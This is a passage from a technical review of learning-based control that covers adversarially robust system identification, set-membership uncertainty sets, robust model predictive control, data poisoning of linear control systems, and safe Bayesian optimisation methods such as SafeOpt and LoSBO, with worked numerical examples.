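Their alternative first uses the ℓ1 estimator to fit a rough model, whose error is proportional to the noise level. It then uses this model to discard every step with a suspiciously large residual and applies least squares to the rest. The final error has one part that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$ and another, proportional to the noise level, that comes from misclassifying steps as clean or attacked. Attacks about as large as the noise pass the filter and bias the estimate, and discarding clean steps with unusually large noise also biases it.

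The experiment's conditions were favourable. The noise had standard deviation 1 and the attacks had size 20, so the filter could separate them easily, and the two-stage method beat the ℓ1 estimator although attacks hit each coordinate 40% of the time. Kim and Lavaei argue that attacks as small as the noise do little harm and that an engineer can treat them as noise. This is plausible for the damage a single push does to the state but less convincing for the model, because a small push that always follows the state shifts the estimate permanently, as the $-0.3x_t$ example showed. A safety proof would have to include this permanent error in the confidence set, and the theorem gives its order but not its numerical size.

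### When whole trajectories are bad

An engineer who can reset the system and repeat the experiment has another defence. Kanakeri and Mitra consider $N$ independent trajectories, of which an adversary may replace up to a fraction η with arbitrary data. The adversary may inspect the data before choosing which trajectories to replace, so the theorem does not require random attack times. The noise in the untouched trajectories needs only a finite fourth moment.

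The engineer divides the trajectories into $K$ groups, runs least squares in each, and takes the geometric median, which is the matrix with the smallest total distance to the $K$ estimates. With one state variable this is the ordinary median, which is far off only if at least half of the group estimates are. If each estimate independently has a 1 in 4 chance of being far off, the median is far off with probability at most $e^{-K/8}$, so without an adversary 24 groups are enough for δ = 0.05. Grouping also restores the logarithmic dependence on 1/δ that least squares loses under heavy-tailed noise.

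With an adversary, the guarantee is

$$\|\hat A - A\| \le \frac{C\,d^{3/2}}{\sqrt{g}}\left(\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\log\frac{1}{\delta}} + \sqrt{\eta}\right)$$

with probability at least 1 − δ, where $g$ is the same eigenvalue as in the least-squares bound. More trajectories shrink the first term but not the second. The √η follows from the grouping. The adversary can spoil $\eta N$ groups by altering one trajectory in each, so the number of groups has to be a multiple of $\eta N$. That leaves on the order of 1/η trajectories per group, and least squares on 1/η trajectories has an error of order √η. To halve this part of the error, the engineer has to cut the corrupted fraction to a quarter.

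Each group also needs enough trajectories for least squares to work, and that number grows with $d^2$. The theorem therefore applies only when η is below a limit proportional to $1/d^2$, which is much smaller than the one-half that the ℓ1 estimator tolerates under its own assumptions. For a system with ten state variables, fewer than 0.5% of the trajectories can be bad, even with all the unspecified constants set to one.

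## Uncertainty sets built from a hard bound on disturbances

The estimators in the previous section tolerate attacks only while enough of the data are clean. An engineer who expects a disturbance at every step can limit its size instead. Suppose she knows a set $W$ that contains every possible disturbance, for example all pushes of at most 1 unit in either direction. She can then discard each model that would have needed a disturbance outside $W$ to produce the recorded states. After $T$ steps, the remaining models are

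$$\Theta_T = \bigcap_{t=0}^{T-1}\{\theta : x_{t+1} - \theta z_t \in W\}.$$

Here $z_t$ lists the state and the input at step $t$, and $\theta$ contains the matrices that multiply them, so $\theta z_t$ is the next state the model predicts without a disturbance. Control engineers have studied this method, called set-membership estimation, since the early 1970s.

The true model's residual is the actual disturbance, which lies in $W$, so no reading can rule out the true model. This argument involves no probability, so it holds even if the disturbances have a non-zero mean, depend on each other, or come from an adaptive adversary who knows the model and sees every state. Li, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Uncertainty Sets of Linear Control Systems via Set Membership*, stress that the set stays valid without any of the statistical assumptions they use elsewhere. The set is also valid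 at all times simultaneously, so the engineer can recompute it after every reading and stop when she likes.

Under the sign-flip attack from the previous section, least squares returned −1 for a system with $a = 0.5$. With $W = [-1, 1]$, each step between 2/3 and −2/3 is consistent with every $a$ from −2.5 to 0.5, which includes the true value at its edge. If the engineer also knows that $|a| < 1$, the remaining values are between −1 and 0.5. The input $u_t = 0.25x_t$ then stabilizes every remaining model, because it multiplies the state by a factor between −0.75 and 0.75. She has still learned very little about $a$, and more data from the same attack won't help, because every step gives the same interval.

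### How fast the set shrinks

Take one state variable with true value $a$, disturbances between $-\bar w$ and $\bar w$, and an engineer who resets the state to 1 before each reading. A reading with disturbance $w$ leaves the interval from $a + w - \bar w$ to $a + w + \bar w$. A push of full strength upwards therefore puts the lower end exactly at the truth, and a full push downwards does the same for the upper end. After $T$ readings the width is

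$$2\bar w - (w_{\text{largest}} - w_{\text{smallest}}).$$

For independent disturbances distributed uniformly over their range, the set's width averages $4\bar w/(T+1)$. With $\bar w = 0.1$ and 100 readings, that is about 0.004, compared with about 0.023 for the usual 95% interval around the average reading. The set's width shrinks like $1/T$ because it depends on the extreme disturbances, while the interval's width shrinks only like $1/\sqrt T$.

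An adversary can keep the uncertainty set from shrinking by choosing only small disturbances. If every disturbance is zero, the width stays at 0.2 forever. Any theorem on how fast the set shrinks therefore has to restrict the disturbances further, and this is where probability enters.

Li and colleagues assume that the disturbances are independent draws from one distribution with mean zero, and that $W$ is a box with the same limit $\bar w$ for each of the $d$ state variables. The limit must be tight: for every ε > 0, each coordinate comes within ε of its upper end with probability at least $q(\varepsilon) > 0$, and likewise for its lower end. The data must also be informative. Given the past, $z_t$ must have a component of size at least σ in any chosen direction with probability at least κ, and its length must stay below a fixed limit. (Adding a little random noise to the input of a robust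 controller achieves this.) The diameter of the set, which is the largest distance between two models in it, then satisfies

$$P\big(\mathrm{diam}(\Theta_T) > r\big) \le C_1\frac{T}{m}\,e^{-\kappa^2 m/8} + C_2\left(1 - q\!\left(\frac{\sigma\kappa r}{16\sqrt d}\right)\right)^{\lceil T/m\rceil}$$

for any block length $m$ below $T$. The constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ depend on the dimensions and on how informative the data are.

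The proof divides the record into blocks of $m$ steps. The first term bounds the probability that some block fails to explore every direction. If every block explores all directions, a model at distance about $r$ from the truth makes a noticeable prediction error at some step in each block. A disturbance close enough to the appropriate end of its range at that step eliminates the model. The second term bounds the probability that, for at least one such model, no block contains such a disturbance.

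If $q(\varepsilon)$ is at least proportional to ε, as it is for uniform and truncated normal disturbances, a block length of order $\log T$ gives a diameter of order

$$\frac{d^{1.5}(d + d_u)^2}{T}$$

with high probability, up to logarithmic factors, where $d_u$ is the number of inputs. This doesn't contradict the $1/\sqrt T$ limit for Gaussian noise mentioned in the previous section, since Gaussian noise has no hard bound.

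The theorem's bound is very loose for a finite record. With one state variable, no inputs, κ = 0.5, uniform disturbances and both constants set to one, 10,000 steps give a 95% bound on the diameter of about $5\bar w/\sigma$. A single reading with $|x_t| = \sigma$ narrows the set to $2\bar w/\sigma$. An engineer can compute the set's actual size from the data by linear programming, without the theorem. In simulations of a Boeing 747's linearised flight dynamics, Li and colleagues found that the sets were smaller than 90% confidence regions from least squares and shrank faster. The sets' size also grew much less with the number of state variables than the formula suggests, and they suspect that the formula's steep dependence on that number is an artifact of the proof.

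Unusually, the failure probability here applies only to the size of the uncertainty set. Unlucky data leaves the set larger than the theorem predicts, so the controller has to be more conservative, but the set still contains the true system.

A box with equal sides is restrictive. In a power grid, renewable generation may fluctuate much more at one site than at another. *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Set Membership Estimation for Linear Systems* (Xu and Li, 2024) allows any bounded convex $W$ with a non-empty interior. If the disturbance can come close to every point on the boundary, the paper's first bound has a rate of $T^{-1/d}$ for typical distributions, where $d$ is the number of state variables. This is worse than the rate for least squares when $d \geq 3$. A weaker condition, which only requires the disturbance to reach certain slices of $W$, gives better rates in some cases.

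The same construction works for nonlinear systems whose unknown coefficients multiply known functions of the state and input. A drone with unknown mass and moments of inertia has this form. Musavi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Sample Identification of Analytic Nonlinear Systems*, prove convergence rates for it under random inputs if the known functions are analytic, meaning that a power series represents them near every point. Polynomials and sines qualify. Functions with kinks may not, and there are counterexamples in which random inputs never reveal the missing coefficients. (Kernel methods, which don't fix the functions in advance, also have error bounds under a hard noise limit.)

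### When the bound is wrong

Everything so far depends on $W$ being correct. Suppose $a = 0.5$, the state is 1 at the start of each reading, and the engineer assumes disturbances of at most 0.1. The first next state is 0.55, so $a$ must lie between 0.45 and 0.65. Then a disturbance of 0.2 exceeds the assumed limit, and the next state is 0.70. That reading allows values from 0.60 to 0.80, so the two readings together leave 0.60 to 0.65. The set now excludes the true value, 0.5, but nothing in the data indicates a problem. The estimate even looks better, because the set is a quarter as wide as it was after the first reading.

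If the disturbance had been 0.3, the next state would have been 0.80 and the reading would have allowed values from 0.70 to 0.90. No value fits both readings, so the set is empty and the engineer knows that an assumption is false. After the first reading, any upward disturbance above 0.25 empties the set in this way. An upward disturbance between 0.1 and 0.25 is more dangerous because it excludes the true value without emptying the set, so the engineer gets no warning.

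Larger violations can also go unnoticed if they are consistent. With the state always reset to 1, the set becomes empty only when the largest and smallest disturbances differ by more than 0.2. A push that varies between 0.2 and 0.4 therefore never empties the set, which shrinks towards the single value 0.8, just as it would if the engineer were learning successfully. Readings at $x = -1$ would reveal such a push, because the same disturbances there give estimates around 0.2. But an adversary who sees the state can reverse the push whenever the state changes sign, making both kinds of reading consistent with 0.8.

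An assumed limit that is too large does much less harm. The truth stays in the set, and Li and colleagues show that, under the same statistical conditions, the set shrinks to a neighbourhood whose size is proportional to the excess. In the example, assuming 0.2 when the true limit is 0.1 leaves a final width of 0.2. An engineer who is unsure should therefore choose the larger limit, as long as she can still find a controller for the resulting set.

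She could also try to learn the limit from the data. The natural estimate is the smallest limit for which at least one model fits every reading:

$$\min_\theta \max_{t<T} \|x_{t+1} - \theta z_t\|_\infty.$$

The true model's maximum residual is at most $\bar w$, so this estimate cannot exceed $\bar w$ and is usually below it. An uncertainty set built directly from the estimate may therefore exclude the true model. Li and colleagues add a margin taken from their convergence theorem, so that the set contains the true model with probability at least 1 − δ and still shrinks like $1/T$. A safety claim based on a learned bound thus again has a failure probability and assumes that disturbances are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. An adversary who applies small disturbances while the engineer collects data, and larger ones afterwards, violates that assumption.

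### From the set to a controller

Model predictive control plans a sequence of inputs over a short horizon, applies the first one, and then plans again from the new state. Lu, Cannon and Koksal-Rivet (2020), in *Robust Adaptive Model Predictive Control*, combine it with set-membership estimation. At each step their controller plans a tube, which is a sequence of regions $X_0, X_1, \dots$ in the state space such that

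$$A(\theta)x + B(\theta)u + w \in X_{k+1} \quad \text{for all } x \in X_k,\ w \in W,\ \theta \in \Theta_t.$$

The input is $u = Kx + v_k$, where the engineer fixes the gain $K$ beforehand and the optimiser chooses the correction $v_k$. Every region must satisfy the limits on states and inputs. The system must also be unable to leave the last region under the fixed gain alone, whichever model in the set is true. The controller minimises the objective function for one representative model but enforces the safety limits for every model in the set.

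The safety proof reuses the previous plan. If the disturbance was in $W$ and the true model was in the set, the new state lies in the region $X_1$ that the controller planned for it. The rest of the old tube is then still a valid plan, and the controller can extend it by repeating the last region. Because the set of models can only shrink, a tube that was safe for the old set is also safe for the new one. So if a safe plan exists at the start, one exists at every later step, and the system never violates its limits. The proof also needs an initial set that contains the true model and a gain $K$ that stabilises every model in it, but it needs no probabilistic assumptions.

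The exact set of models gains faces as measurements arrive and eventually becomes too complex to use in real time. Lu and colleagues therefore enclose it in a polytope, a flat-sided shape, with fixed face directions. This is safe because the polytope never excludes a model that is in the exact set. It still converges to the true model with probability 1 if the disturbance bound is tight and the inputs remain informative enough. They also add a reward for informative inputs to the cost. In a simulated system with three unknown parameters, the set shrank to 16.6% of its initial size after 100 steps with this reward and to 18.3% without it. The system stayed within its limits in every run.

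A robust controller loses less performance to caution when its uncertainty set is tighter. In a tracking simulation by Li and colleagues, a robust predictive controller that used set-membership estimates soon performed as well as one that knew the exact model. The controller took longer to reach that performance when it used least-squares confidence regions.

Lu and colleagues analyse an inexact bound only when it is too large. If $W$ extends beyond the true range of disturbances by at most ρ, the exact set converges to within $\rho\sqrt{N/\beta}$ of the true parameters, where β measures how much exploration the data contain over any $N$ consecutive steps. The safety proof still holds, but the larger $W$ widens the tube and may leave no safe plan at the start.

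If $W$ is too small, the proof fails in two places. A disturbance outside $W$ can push the state out of the region $X_1$, so that the old plan no longer applies. It can also exclude the true model from the uncertainty set, and this error remains after the disturbance has passed. Suppose the controller in the example above must lower the state from 1 as far as possible without going below 0.3. With the correct interval of 0.45 to 0.65, it can choose $u = -0.05$, and the true system ends at 0.35 or higher. With the false interval of 0.60 to 0.65, it chooses $u = -0.2$. The true system then reaches $0.3 + w$, so any negative disturbance violates the limit, even one well within the assumed bound of 0.1.

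The truth can't re-enter the set later either, because each new set is a subset of the old one, and the safety proof relies on this property. A partial remedy, suggested by the fan experiment in the first section, is to compare measurements with the assumed bound during operation and switch to a cautious backup when they disagree.

### Low regret is a different guarantee

Online nonstochastic control also allows an adversary to choose bounded disturbances at every step, but it bounds a cost instead of keeping the state in a safe region. At each step the controller pays $c_t(x_t, u_t)$, for example the squared distance from a planned path plus the energy used. Its regret after $T$ steps is

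$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t(x_t, u_t) \;-\; \min_{\pi \in \Pi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t(x_t^\pi, u_t^\pi),$$

where Π is a class of fixed policies, and $x_t^\pi$ and $u_t^\pi$ are the states and inputs that policy π would have produced under the same disturbances. Regret is therefore the excess cost over the best fixed policy in hindsight.

A typical algorithm is given $A$, $B$ and a stabilising controller. After each step it calculates the disturbance, $w_t = x_{t+1} - Ax_t - Bu_t$, and adds a weighted sum of recent disturbances to the next control input. The states and inputs depend linearly on the weights, so if the costs are convex, the total cost is convex in the weights. The algorithm can then improve the weights with a small gradient step each time it observes a cost. For every sequence of disturbances within the bound, with no failure probability, the regret grows roughly like $\sqrt T$, so the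 average excess cost per step tends to zero.

A controller can have a low total cost and still crash. Suppose the cost is the distance in metres by which a drone strays outside its corridor, and the regret bound for 10,000 steps is 100. The drone's average cost per step is then at most one centimetre more than that of the best fixed policy. But the same bound allows the drone to be 5 metres outside the corridor at 20 separate steps, even if the best fixed policy would never have left it. If every fixed policy in the class leaves the corridor often, low regret only means that the drone does not do much worse. A regret bound also gives no probability of leaving the corridor, so it can't replace a claim such as "safe with probability at least 95%".

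To keep the drone inside the corridor, the designer has to add that constraint at every step, as the tube controller does. Li and colleagues note that work on online control with constraints also assumes bounded disturbances. Adding the constraint therefore brings back the misspecification problem along with the safety guarantee.

### Poisoned recordings

A bound on physical disturbances does not cover changes to the recording. Suppose someone alters the recorded state at step $t$ by $\Delta x_t$ and the recorded input by $\Delta u_t$. Under the true model, the altered record then appears to contain the disturbance

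$$w_t + \Delta x_{t+1} - A\,\Delta x_t - B\,\Delta u_t.$$

Russo (2022) proves in *Analysis and Detectability of Offline Data Poisoning Attacks on Linear Dynamical Systems* that the true model remains consistent with the record if and only if all these apparent disturbances lie in $W$. If the noise is unbounded, this condition always holds, but the data can never rule out a model with certainty. If $W$ is bounded, poisoning can remove the true model from the set of consistent models, as can a real disturbance outside $W$.

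An engineer can enlarge $W$ to account for the alterations only if she can bound their size. For $a = 0.5$, a disturbance limit of 0.1 and recorded states that are each off by at most 0.02, the apparent disturbance is at most 0.1 + 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.13. She doesn't know $a$, so she has to use its largest plausible size. Lu and colleagues do something similar for measurement noise with a known bound. They also widen the start of the tube, because the controller no longer knows the current state exactly.

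Poisoning is especially harmful to the direct design methods from the first section, which can prove that a controller stabilises every system consistent with the data. When the data are noise-free and the inputs varied enough, only one linear system is consistent with them. If the data have been poisoned, this is the wrong system, and the proof, though correct, does not show that the controller stabilises the real one.

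Digge, Vanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis*, consider an attacker who can read the experimental data and change the stored states before the engineer designs the controller. The attacker does not change the inputs, since the engineer chose them and might notice, and does not tamper with the physical system, its sensors or its motors. The attacker knows neither the matrices $A$ and $B$ nor the design method, and assumes only that the controller will stabilise whatever system the altered data describe. The alterations can be of any size.

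Digge and colleagues prove that such an attacker can always succeed when the data are noise-free and come from a controllable linear system (one whose inputs can steer it to any state). Every linear feedback controller that stabilises the apparent system then makes the real one unstable. The altered states can also form a trajectory of a genuine linear system, so a check that the record fits some linear model will pass.

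They tested this on a simulated chemical reactor with four state variables and two inputs, using only 15 steps of recorded data. The design software found a controller and certified it as stabilising. When they applied it to the true reactor model, the state grew exponentially, and all four modes were unstable. The result was the same with random noise of up to 0.05 in the data, although the proof doesn't cover that case.

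Digge and colleagues describe the attack as difficult to detect, but they ran no detection test. Their evidence is that the altered record is consistent with a linear system and that the design software reports no problem. In their own simulation, however, the altered states soon became far larger than the true ones, which an engineer who knows a reactor's normal range of temperatures and pressures might well notice. She could also fit a model and compare it with the physics, a step that direct methods skip. A short supervised trial with trustworthy sensors should also reveal a controller this bad, since the attack ends before the controller is in use.

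Smaller alterations are a more realistic concern. *Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods* (Russo and Proutiere, 2021) considers an attacker who knows the design method but not the system. The attacker can change both inputs and outputs, but only by a limited amount and at a limited fraction of data points. In the paper's experiments, small, carefully chosen changes severely degraded the controller and sometimes made the system unstable. Inputs that excite the system more strongly normally help the designer, but they could also make the attacks more effective.

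Russo's later paper examines which statistical tests would catch such changes when the engineer uses least squares. One test checks whether the recorded inputs help to explain the states. In an example with 1,000 samples and falsified inputs, the test statistic was 0.15, against 233 for the clean data. A second test compares the size of the residuals with the known noise level. An attack that doesn't depend on the noise can't reduce the expected size of the residuals and generally increases it. In a simulated system with four state variables and 200 samples, this test easily caught attacks designed only to do as much damage as possible, even when the changes to the data were small.

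But an attacker who knows the tests can design an attack that passes them. In another simulation with 500 samples, Russo allowed the data and each test statistic to change by at most 5%. The estimate of $A$ was wrong by about 2 in matrix norm, yet the residuals and their correlations showed no sign of an anomaly. For comparison, every matrix that met the contraction condition in the previous section had norm below 1. So even if the data pass all these tests, an engineer can't assume that her confidence set contains the true system.

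Russo suggests watermarking or encrypting the data, which makes tampering harder to carry out or hide, regardless of the data's statistics. This protects a reading only once the sensor system has secured it, so if someone has already deceived the sensor, the protected record will contain the false value.

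## Tuning a controller safely with Gaussian processes

The methods described so far use data to learn how a system moves. Often the engineer already has a controller and only wants better settings for it, such as the gain that determines how hard a drone brakes. She can try settings on the real drone and score each flight. But one bad setting can crash it, so every trial has to be safe.

Let $f(x)$ be the true score of setting $x$, for instance the drone's lowest height in a test manoeuvre. A setting is safe if $f(x) \ge h$ for a chosen threshold $h$. The engineer doesn't know $f$, and a trial at $x_t$ gives her only a noisy score, $y_t = f(x_t) + \varepsilon_t$. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2026) describes a common approach, which is to model $f$ with a Gaussian process and try only settings that are safe with high probability.

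### A band around the unknown score

Gaussian process regression starts from a kernel $k(x,x')$, which states how closely the scores of two settings are related. A typical kernel equals 1 when the settings coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart, over a distance called the length scale. The estimate at any setting is a weighted sum of the recorded scores, $\mu(x) = \sum_t w_t y_t$. The weights minimise

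$$\Big\|k(\cdot,x) - \sum_t w_t\,k(\cdot,x_t)\Big\|_k^2 + \lambda^2 \sum_t w_t^2,$$

and the minimum value is $\sigma^2(x)$. The first term is small when the tested settings resemble $x$. The second measures how much noise the weights let through, where λ is the standard deviation of the noise that the engineer enters into the regression. So $\sigma(x)$ is small near well-tested settings and close to 1 far from them.

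The norm $\|\cdot\|_k$ measures how complicated a function is under the chosen kernel. It is the norm of the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), which contains weighted sums of copies of the kernel, $\sum_i \alpha_i k(\cdot,z_i)$. Such a sum has squared norm $\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j k(z_i,z_j)$.

A safety proof needs a band of the form

$$|f(x) - \mu_t(x)| \le \beta_t\,\sigma_t(x) \quad \text{for all settings } x \text{ and all trials } t,$$

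with probability at least 1 − δ. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, stress that this probability concerns only the noise, while $f$ is one fixed function. Unlike the pointwise band of Fisac and colleagues, this one has to be uniform, because the search chooses each new setting after seeing the earlier scores.

### How SafeOpt chooses the next trial

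SafeOpt, an algorithm from 2015, turns the band into a search. The engineer supplies at least one setting that she knows to be safe and a limit $L$ on how fast the score can change between settings. Each round then has four steps:

1. Compute the lower limit $\ell(x) = \mu(x) - \beta\sigma(x)$ and the upper limit $\mu(x) + \beta\sigma(x)$, keeping the tightest limits found so far.
2. Add a setting $x'$ to the safe set if some setting $x$ already in the set satisfies $\ell(x) - L\,|x - x'| \ge h$.
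3. Within the safe set, mark the settings that could still be the best one and those whose test could enlarge the set.
4. Test the marked setting with the widest band, and update the regression.

Suppose the drone must stay above 0.3 m, and a gain of 0.5 has an estimated lowest height of 0.60 m with σ = 0.05. With β = 2, the lower limit is 0.50 m. If the height changes by at most 1 m per unit of gain, SafeOpt may try every gain between 0.3 and 0.7. With β = 5, the lower limit is 0.35 m, and the range shrinks to 0.45–0.55. With β = 7, the lower limit is 0.25 m, so no new setting passes this test.

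If $L$ is correct, then with probability at least 1 − δ the band holds and the algorithm never tests an unsafe setting during the run. "Safe" here refers to $f(x)$, the score without noise. This makes no difference when the noise comes from the height sensor. But if the scores vary because of gusts, the drone can still dip below 0.3 m at a setting that counts as safe.

### What β contains

The error of the estimate has two parts:

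$$f(x) - \mu(x) = \Big(f(x) - \sum_t w_t f(x_t)\Big) - \sum_t w_t \varepsilon_t.$$

The first part would remain even if the scores were exact. It is at most $B\sigma(x)$ if $B$ is an upper bound on the norm $\|f\|_k$. The second part comes from the noise. If the noise is sub-Gaussian with scale $R$, given everything that happened before, the band holds with

$$\beta_t = B + \frac{R}{\lambda}\sqrt{\ln\det\!\Big(I + \frac{K_t}{\lambda^2}\Big) + 2\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}.$$

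The matrix $K_t$ contains the kernel values between all pairs of tested settings. If the noise is Gaussian, the log-determinant is twice the information that the scores carry about $f$. It grows when the tests are spread out. Older theorems replaced it with its largest possible value, which made the band wider and harder to compute. The engineer can compute every term in the formula above from her list of trials, except $B$ and $R$.

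With $B = 10$, $R = 0.01$, λ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the log-determinant after 20 trials is at most 20 ln 101, or about 92, so the noise part of β is at most 1.01 and β lies between 10 and 11.1. Reducing δ from 1% to 0.01% adds about 0.1 at most. At these values the engineer can choose almost any confidence level without widening the band much, but the band's reliability still depends on her value of $B$.

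### Simulated violations

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, knew of no implementation of SafeOpt that used a β from the theorem. Programmers instead set β to a constant such as 2, 3 or 4, because the theorem's β made the confidence bands so wide that the search could not progress. The theorem no longer applies with such a constant, though it might still work in practice, and some published applications report success with one. But an engineer can't look for a good constant by trial and error if a bad one could cause a crash.

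To test the usual constant of 2, they generated 100 random functions with norm exactly 10 and simulated 10,000 noisy data sets of 100 readings for each function. The band failed to contain the whole function in an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation between functions was 3,882, close to the largest possible with that average, so the band must have failed almost always for some functions and almost never for others.

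They then ran the search with each safety threshold slightly below the function's average value, so that some settings were safe and others were not. They gave SafeOpt a random safe starting point and a limit $L$ 10% above the function's steepest slope. Each run had 20 trials, and they repeated it 10,000 times per function with fresh noise. Where they used the theorem's β, they set δ = 0.01.

| Version of SafeOpt | Runs that never got started | Unsafe runs, average over functions | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
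|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| Theorem's β, $B$ = 2.5 (too small) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Theorem's β, $B$ = 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0 | 0 | 82.45% |
| Theorem's β, $B$ = 20 (too large) | 68.34% | 0 | 0 | 76.69% |

Final performance is how far the chosen setting lies above the threshold, as a percentage of the best possible.

On the worst function, β = 2 led to unsafe trials in 2,862 of 10,000 runs, and the understated $B$ did so in 1,338. The theorem's limit is 100. An engineer has one drone with one score function, and the guarantee is supposed to hold for that function, whichever it is, so a low average rate over all functions is not enough. The understated $B$ has an average rate of 0.859%, which is below the 1% limit, but its rate on the worst function is 13.38%.

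With the correct $B$ there were no violations, but almost a third of the runs never started. Doubling $B$ to be cautious kept more than two-thirds of the runs from starting. So an engineer who doesn't know $B$ can't simply choose a very large value.

The kernel can also be wrong. In another experiment, the regression used a length scale four times too long, and SafeOpt again made unsafe trials. The published figures are inconsistent (12.57% of all runs, but only 943 of 10,000 for the worst function), though both are far above 1%. Fiedler and colleagues (2021) show that the band can remain valid despite a moderate error in the kernel, if the engineer can bound the error and widens the band to match.

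### Why an engineer can't look up B

An engineer may know a drone's mass, its maximum thrust and roughly how its sensors err, but none of this translates into an RKHS norm. Fiedler and colleagues go through the known mathematical descriptions of the norm, such as an energy that penalises rapid oscillation, and find none that turns realistic prior knowledge into a number. The assumption that $f$ has a finite norm is often mild, but a numerical bound on that norm is hard to obtain.

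The norm also depends on the kernel. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) lists the exact norms of some simple functions under three common kernels of increasing smoothness. The function $\sin(2\pi x)$ on the interval from −1 to 1 has norm 4.5 under the roughest kernel, 21.2 under the next and 64.7 under the smoothest. The function $|x|$ has norm 1.5 under the roughest kernel, but its kink at zero makes its norm infinite under the other two.

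A finite set of scores also can't provide the upper bound on the norm of $f$ that safety requires. If the scores are exact, the smallest norm of any function that passes through them is a lower bound on the norm of $f$. But $f$ may have a narrow dip between two tested settings that the scores don't show, and that dip can make its norm arbitrarily large.

### Relying on a slope limit instead

Fiedler and colleagues propose to take $B$ out of the safety argument. Their algorithm is called Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation, or LoSBO. It assumes that the score changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance and that the noise never exceeds a known limit $E$. After a trial at $x_t$ it adds to the safe set every setting $x$ with

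$$y_t - E - L\,|x - x_t| \ge h.$$

The true score at $x_t$ is at least $y_t - E$, and it can drop by at most $L|x - x_t|$ between $x_t$ and $x$, so $f(x) \ge h$. This proof involves no randomness, so the guarantee has no δ. Set membership in the previous section uses the same kind of hard-bound reasoning.

LoSBO still uses the Gaussian process to choose which safe setting to try next, but a bad kernel or β can now only slow the search. In the simulations, LoSBO had no violations, failed to start in 0.018% of runs and reached 90.90% of the best possible performance, more than any version of SafeOpt. It could use the optimistic β = 2 because safety no longer depended on β. However, SafeOpt's proof that the search eventually finds the best safely reachable setting does not apply to LoSBO. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO gets stuck on some functions, although they never saw this happen.

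SafeOpt and LoSBO both search a grid, which becomes impractical with more than about three parameters. A further variant instead searches inside balls around each tested setting, where the slope limit guarantees safety, and it has been run with up to ten parameters.

The simulations gave LoSBO a correct slope limit and a correct noise limit, so they don't show what happens when either is wrong. In the drone example, suppose the measured height is 0.60 m, with $E$ = 0.05, $L$ = 1 and a threshold of 0.3 m. LoSBO then certifies all gains within 0.25 of the tested one. If the true slope can reach 2, the height at the edge of that range may be only 0.05 m.

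Researchers disagree about whether $L$ is easier to obtain than $B$. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that an engineer can derive a slope limit from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation, and at least understands what the limit means. Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues (2025), including co-authors from the supplier ZF, apply the approach to cars in *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control*. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, object that both the slope limit and the noise limit are unknown in practice, and that estimating the slope is about as hard as estimating the norm.

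Their paper also contains an example that counts against any single slope limit $L$. The system $x_{k+1} = ax_k$ converges to zero for $a = 0.9999$ and diverges for $a = 1.0001$. After 100,000 steps from a state of 1, the first has almost reached zero and the second has passed 22,000. A controller's score can therefore be nearly flat over most of its range and drop sharply at the edge of stability, where an accurate $L$ matters most for safety. An $L$ large enough to cover the drop would stop the search everywhere else. The engineer can avoid this by capping the score or shortening the test, but she has to think of it beforehand because she can't measure the drop safely.

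An engineer can argue about the slope limit with someone who knows the machine, which is a clear advantage over $B$. For a drone she can simulate well, LoSBO is probably the more defensible choice.

### Estimating B from data

Tokmak and colleagues keep $B$ and estimate it during the search. At each step, their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that agree with the scores so far, up to the noise, and calculates the norm of each. It discards some of the largest norms and uses the largest one left as $B$. A binomial formula much like the one for test flights in the first section determines how many it may discard. A neural network also predicts the norm, but it can only raise the estimate, so the guarantee does not depend on the network.

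With confidence 1 − κ, the run is safe with probability at least (1 − γ)(1 − δ), where γ is the allowed probability that $B$ is too small. In the experiments, κ and δ were 1% and γ was 10%, so the run was guaranteed to be safe with probability at least 89%, at 99% confidence. SafeOpt guarantees safety with 99% probability, but requires knowing $B$.

The premise is also hard to satisfy, because the norm of the real score function and the norms of the random functions must be independent draws from the same distribution. The engineer's software generates the random functions, but $f$ depends on the drone. Tokmak and colleagues concede that the premise amounts to being able to sample from the distribution that $f$ actually comes from, and that they are in effect using a Bayesian prior. They reply that guessing $B$ in advance also restricts which functions are possible, and that their estimate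 at least improves as scores come in. That is a fair reply, but the 89% still depends on how well the generator represents $f$, and the formula has no term to account for a dip in $f$ that is sharper than the generator tends to produce.

The method underestimated the norm for only two of 200 simulated functions, although the test functions came from a similar generator. On a function with norm 5, SafeOpt made unsafe trials when it assumed a norm of 1 and failed to find the best setting in time when it assumed 25. The new algorithm found the best setting without any unsafe trials. It also tuned the balancing controller of a real rotating pendulum in 30 trials, all safe.

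Wenzel and colleagues instead estimate the norm of $f$ by extrapolation. They evaluate $f$ on finer and finer grids and calculate the norm of the simplest function through each set of points. This norm rises towards the norm of $f$, and for certain kernels the gap provably shrinks as a power of the grid spacing. They fit that power law to the calculated norms and use its limit at zero spacing as the estimate. For $\sin(2\pi x)$ under the roughest kernel, the estimate was 4.4986 and the true value was 4.4988.

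A second version is meant to give an upper bound, and they report that it always did. Their table has one exception, where the bound for the same function, 4.4987, is very slightly too low. This illustrates their remark that the method is partly heuristic on any finite grid.

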